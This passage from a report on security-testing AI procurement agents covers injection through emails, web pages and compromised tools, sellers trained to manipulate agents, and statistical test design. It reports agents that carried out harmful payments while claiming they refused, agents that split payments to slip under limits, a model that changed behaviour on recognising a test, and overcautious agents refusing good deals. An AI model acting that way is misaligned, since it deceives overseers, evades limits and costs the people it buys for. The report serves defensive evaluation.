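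| Compromised tool | The prices or account numbers that one tool returns | The payment goes to the attacker |

Each attacker gets a fixed number of attempts and a fixed budget, and its score is the money it keeps. Sellers and rival agents can improve their tactics through the profit-driven search described earlier. The test should include the compromised tool, which is easy to leave out because it requires an attacker with more access. Chen and colleagues found that text planted in an agent's tools worked more often than text planted in emails and web pages. A test that checked each source separately would have missed one of their attacks, in which harmless-looking notes in an email, a chat message and a calendar combined to make the agent change a contact's details and then send that contact a deposit.

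### Covering every stage of an order

| Stage | Difficult condition | Where the result appears |
|---|---|---|
| Need | The request doesn't mention the motor's voltage | The item ordered |
| Search | A planted page recommends a fake supplier | The supplier paid |
| Comparison | The worst product has invented sales figures | The item ordered and its price |
| Bargaining | A seller trained on its profits asks for the budget | The agreed price |
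| Authority to pay | A seller offers to bill a $900 item as two $450 orders | The orders placed that day |
| Payment | An invoice has new bank details, or a payment times out | The company's bank account |
| After the sale | A box of ten parts arrives with eight | The refund received |

The split order is worth testing because a $500 limit per order does not stop it. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) tested software that watches agents' payments for fraud. Srivastava and Paul both work for Gordon AI, which built the software. It caught 53% of the 30 cases in which an agent split payments to stay under a limit, but with so few cases that figure is uncertain by nearly 20 percentage points either way. They also tested a widely used security scanner, which did not flag a sentence in which an agent planned to split a payment. The scanner was working, since it caught a well-known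 jailbreak, but it wasn't built to look for payment evasion.

Some of these conditions can arise without an attacker. In the traffic that Srivastava and Paul simulated, 20.3% of payments failed, agents retried 70% of those, and 65% of the retries caused a duplicate payment, so about 9% of all payments were made twice. PYMNTS's *Commerce Test Shows Where AI Agents Break Down* reports that Alibaba.com tested 13 models on 107 real merchant tasks. The best, Claude Opus 5, finished 61.7% of them. Agents had particular trouble with return disputes, shipping routes with several legs, and landed cost, which is the price including freight and duties. For example, a $470 motor with $45 of freight would exceed the $500 limit even if everyone involved were honest.

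Other losses build up slowly. Mao and colleagues argue that existing benchmarks don't combine irreversible payments, settlement between agents and cumulative manipulation, and that slow attacks need to be measured over days or weeks. Testers could have one agent place 50 orders in sequence without resetting its memory. A supplier that raised a $200 price by 2% with each order would be charging about $328 after 25 increases, although no single increase would look alarming.

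### Scoring from accounts and orders

Testers should score what happened to the money and the goods, because an agent's account can mislead them. Chen and colleagues checked the final state of each simulated service, such as whether PayPal had processed a payment, and found that some agents often carried out a harmful action and then said they refused to do it. A tester who read only the final reply would count that refusal as a success.

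In a simulation, the testers can decide what each product is worth to the company without telling the agent. A motor that fits might be worth $450, and one that doesn't fit might be worth nothing. The main measure is then

loss per transaction = average surplus with honest sellers − average surplus with attackers

Suppose the agent places 200 orders with honest sellers, then the same 200 with a dishonest seller that has already practised on it. An order that ends without a purchase counts as zero. The numbers in the table are invented.

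| Measure | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per transaction | The formula above | $60 − $35 = $25 |
| Constraint violations | Orders that break a limit ÷ all orders | 3 ÷ 200 = 1.5% |
| Dominated deals | Deals worse than buying nothing ÷ all deals | 18 ÷ 180 = 10% |
| Attacker's return on cost | (Money kept − cost) ÷ cost | ($4,000 − $500) ÷ $500 = 7 |
| Data disclosed | Runs in which a secret leaks ÷ all runs | 12 ÷ 200 = 6% |
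| Losses reversed | Money recovered within 60 days ÷ money lost | $1,000 ÷ $5,000 = 20% |
| Harm to counterparties | Unpaid goods, withheld refunds and losses from the agent's lies | $300 |
| Good deals refused | Suitable honest offers refused ÷ all suitable honest offers | 8 ÷ 200 = 4% |

Data disclosure is the only measure for which testers need the agent's messages as well as its accounts. They can make leaks easier to find by using a different secret in each run, such as a budget of $487 in one and $463 in the next, and searching everything the agent sends for that number. They would still have to read a sample of the messages, because the search would miss a phrase like "a little under $500", which also reveals the budget.

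Testers should also count orders that the agent garbles. Wang and colleagues excluded games in which a player's output wasn't a valid move, which was reasonable for a study of bargaining tactics. But a procurement agent that sends an unreadable order may leave the company without a part it needs.

#### How much do honest prices vary?

The honest runs need realistic prices, because honest sellers don't always charge what they first quoted. In Srivastava and Paul's simulated traffic, 14.6% of honest purchases cost over 15% more than the quoted price. To avoid flagging too many of these, their price check had to tolerate increases of up to 45%, which would allow a $435 bill on a $300 quote. With that tolerance, it caught only 3% of overcharging sellers.

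A tolerance low enough to catch more of them would also have refused about a fifth of legitimate traffic. The simulation was based on real payments with a median value of less than one cent, so a company buying motors should measure how much its own suppliers' prices vary.

Srivastava and Paul know of no earlier agent-security benchmark that tests whether someone improperly extracted value, but Wang and colleagues had measured something very similar in their bargaining games six months before.

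### How many trials are enough?

Some failures are rare but expensive, such as sending $500 to a thief. If an agent fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

An agent that sends money to a thief in 0.5% of orders has about a 61% chance (0.995¹⁰⁰) of passing a 100-trial test without a single failure.

To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.5%, testers need enough clean trials that an agent with that rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing:

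*n* > ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.995) ≈ 598

A shortcut called the rule of three gives almost the same answer. After *n* clean trials, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 ÷ *n*, so 600 clean trials give 0.5%. Srivastava and Paul use this rule when one of their detectors raises no false alarms in 80 tries, reporting a false alarm rate of up to 3.8% rather than zero.

A limit of 0.5% may still be too high. If the company places 10,000 orders a year and each failure costs $500, it would lose $25,000 a year at that rate.

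A test that allows no failures also rejects many good agents. The table shows how many trials testers need if they allow a few failures, and how often an agent with a true failure rate of 0.1% would pass.

| Failures allowed | Trials needed | Chance that the better agent passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 598 | 55% |
| 1 | 947 | 76% |
| 2 | 1,258 | 87% |

Testers have to choose a row before they start, because the 95% confidence no longer holds if they add trials after each failure until the agent passes.

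The trials also have to be different enough from one another. Visa's shopping benchmark showed that failures cluster by task, so repeating a task adds less information than trying a new one. If testers run *m* trials of each task and the correlation between those trials is *ρ*, the number of independent trials is roughly

*n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

With 40 tasks, 15 trials of each and a correlation of 0.2, the 600 trials provide only about as much information as 158 independent ones, which raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 0.5% to about 1.9%.

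#### Why an adaptive attacker breaks the bound

The calculation assumes that future orders will resemble a random sample of the test orders, but an attacker chooses what the agent sees. Suppose a dishonest seller could word a listing in 1,000 ways, and one of them always fools the agent. Testers who pick 600 wordings at random, with repeats allowed, have a 55% chance of missing it. A seller who tries the wordings one by one will find it after about 500 attempts on average. From then on, every agent that reads the listing fails, although the failure rate estimated from the test was below 0.5%.

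Against an adaptive attacker, testers should count whole searches instead of individual attempts. If ten independent searches of 200 attempts each all fail, the 95% upper limit on the share of such searches that would succeed is about 26%. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 failed searches with no successes, or 11,800 attempts. Even then, the result applies only to attackers with similar skills and budgets.

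Plotting the attacker's profit after 10, 50, 100 and 200 attempts would be more informative. If profit is still rising at 200, the testers stopped too early, and a patient attacker would probably take more than they measured.

### From simulation to real money

The tests should start where mistakes cost nothing.

| Step | Money at risk | What testers learn |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Payment code | None | Whether it blocks a $501 order, an unknown recipient or a second use of the same mandate |
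| 2. Simulated honest sellers | None | How often the agent makes mistakes or refuses good deals |
| 3. Simulated attackers | None | How much each attacker can take |
| 4. Real payments to the testers' own shops | Mostly fees, since the money comes back | Whether real payment systems behave like the simulated ones |
| 5. Real suppliers, with a $50 cap and human approval | At most $10,000 over 200 orders | What the simulation left out |
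| 6. The full $500 limit, with monitoring | Up to $500 per order | Whether losses stay within the expected range |

Step 3 is safe only because testers can reset the simulation after each theft. In step 4, they can set up dishonest shops on the real web, as long as only the test agent can reach them. In step 5, 200 orders without a theft would show only that the theft rate is probably below about 1.5%, so live orders can't replace the simulations. Live orders are more useful for finding unexpected problems, such as a checkout page that the agent can't read.

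Visa has taken a similar approach. Small Business Trends' *Visa Leads Push for AI-Powered Shopping as Secure Transactions Take Off* reports that by December 2025 more than 30 partners were building in Visa's sandbox and agents had made hundreds of controlled purchases with real money. The Paypers' *Visa expands agentic commerce access in Europe* describes the next step, in which agents bought from participating merchants within limits consumers set.

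More than 150 card issuers were "pressure-testing" agent payments by September 2026, according to Forestell. He says the aim is to prove that Visa's systems can tell a person from software. Such testing is necessary, but it doesn't show that the software can resist a dishonest seller.

#### When to test again

A pass applies only to the version of the agent that was tested. A new model can change every choice the agent makes, so the company should repeat everything from step 2. If the company adds a tool, it should test new attacks through that tool, and if it adds a payment protocol, it should repeat steps 1 and 4.

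After every update, however small, the company should also rerun a short list of old attacks, to catch lost protections like Bankr's missing block.

### What can payment certification teach?

The payment industry already tests card equipment before shops and customers use it. EMVCo, a technical body owned by six card networks, writes the specifications for chip and contactless payments. According to its *An Introduction to: EMVCo Approvals and Evaluations for In-Person Payments* (2025), independent laboratories test the products and EMVCo reviews their reports. EMVCo separates functional approval, which shows that a product works, from security evaluation, which shows that it resists attack. Visa's shopping benchmark resembles the functional test, but an agent also needs a security evaluation.

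Card terminals go through three levels of testing (EMVCo, 2025). Level 1 covers how the terminal exchanges data with a card, Level 2 covers its payment software, and Level 3 covers its connection to the wider payment system. The card networks, rather than EMVCo, decide which tests to require and set the rules on fraud liability. They could similarly refuse payments from agents that haven't passed an independent test.

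Parts of the system would not suit agents. Level 1 approvals last four years, but Anthropic replaced Claude Opus 5 with Opus 5.5 after about two months. EMVCo also lets a manufacturer reuse approved parts in a family of similar terminals without testing them again. The GPT-5.2 results from two kinds of agent software suggest that this would be risky for agents, because a model that resists attacks in one system may not resist them in another. Finally, terminals are tested against a specification that defines the correct response to each message, and no comparable specification exists for judging whether an agent has negotiated a good deal.

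EMVCo (2026) released a draft framework for agent payments in September. It would give banks, merchants and agents a shared record of what a consumer has authorised, including budgets that cover several purchases. Such a budget could catch the $900 item billed as two orders. EMVCo may also develop standard ways to identify agents, but its announcement proposes no tests of how well they make purchases.

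### Objections to the plan

#### It costs too much

Chen and colleagues spent about 16,000 hours of expert work over 20 months, plus $120,000 on model use. A company with 40 staff can't do that. If it places 1,000 orders a year and loses $25 on one in 20, its annual loss is only $1,250.

But most of the work only has to be done once. Chen and colleagues have released their platform for others to use, and a developer or an independent laboratory could run steps 2 and 3 for thousands of customers. The company itself could check its own payment limits and place some small live orders. Ten searches of 200 attempts for each of the four attackers would take 8,000 runs, or $8,000 if a run costs $1. Sharing tests makes sense at that price, but the sum is small for a developer with many customers and doesn't justify skipping them.

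#### The simulation isn't realistic

Simulated sellers may be easier or harder to deal with than real ones, and real data can also be unrepresentative. One agent made 81.6% of the real payments available to Srivastava and Paul, so they avoided copying that agent's behavior into their benchmark.

A simulation can show how much a dishonest seller takes when the agent meets one, and steps 4 and 5 check that figure. The testers choose how many simulated sellers are dishonest, so the results can't show how many real sellers are.

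Testers can also check the test. Srivastava and Paul weakened their detectors by known amounts and confirmed that the benchmark ranked them in the right order. Testers of the procurement agent could do the same by removing some of its safety instructions. If the weakened agent scores as well as the original, either the removed instructions had no effect or the test can't detect their effect.

#### The model may recognise the test

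This objection is harder to answer, because recognising a test can make a model behave better or worse. Claude Fable 5, for example, skipped a payment after recognising that it was being tested.

Testers can remove obvious clues that a shop is simulated, such as the name "Seller 1", and have the agent place the same orders in the simulation and with real shops. If the agent broke a limit in 2% of 200 simulated orders and 8% of 200 live ones, the difference would probably not be due to chance. Samples of that size would be too small to detect a gap of one percentage point.

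#### Developers will train to the test

Once a test is public, a developer can train an agent on its attacks and raise the score without making the agent much safer. Training on known attacks is still useful, since real attackers will also try them, but measuring the improvement with the same attacks can overstate how much safer the agent has become.

Wang and colleagues suggest training a new attacker against the agent after each round of improvements, then measuring the losses again. An independent laboratory should do this with orders and products that the developer hasn't seen. Srivastava and Paul published most of their code but withheld the part that generates adaptive attacks. Withholding attacks makes it harder for outsiders to check the results, so a laboratory could publish its old attacks each time it writes new ones.

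#### The safest agent buys nothing

An agent can get a perfect security score by refusing every deal, so the list of measures includes good deals refused. In the earlier example, the agent averaged $60 per order with honest sellers and $35 with the dishonest one. It refused 4% of good deals, so the good deals it completed were worth $62.50 on average.

Suppose a stricter version refuses 40% of good deals but loses nothing to dishonest sellers. It averages $37.50 per order whoever the seller is. The original agent does better unless more than 90% of sellers are dishonest.

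If the attackers are instead thieves, and every order with a dishonest seller costs the company the full $500, the stricter version is better once about 4% of sellers are dishonest. The right amount of caution therefore depends on the kind of attack as well as its frequency, which a single security score would not show.

A more secure agent isn't always much less useful. Of the capable agents that Chen and colleagues tested, Google's agent software with Gemini 3 Pro completed the most ordinary tasks, 87.0%, but outsiders' attacks succeeded against it 55.7% of the time. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 completed 80.8% of ordinary tasks, and the attacks succeeded 25.2% of the time. Both models are now old. They also ran in different software, so the comparison doesn't show whether the model or the software made the difference.

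The company can also send doubtful orders to a manager instead of refusing them. Srivastava and Paul assume that a human review costs $1, which is 143 times their median payment of $0.007 but only 0.2% of a $500 order. If the stricter agent sent 40% of its orders to the manager, the reviews would cost 40 cents per order on average, far less than the $25 it loses by refusing good deals. This works only if the manager keeps reading the requests carefully, so the test should also check whether the manager catches bad orders mixed in with good ones.
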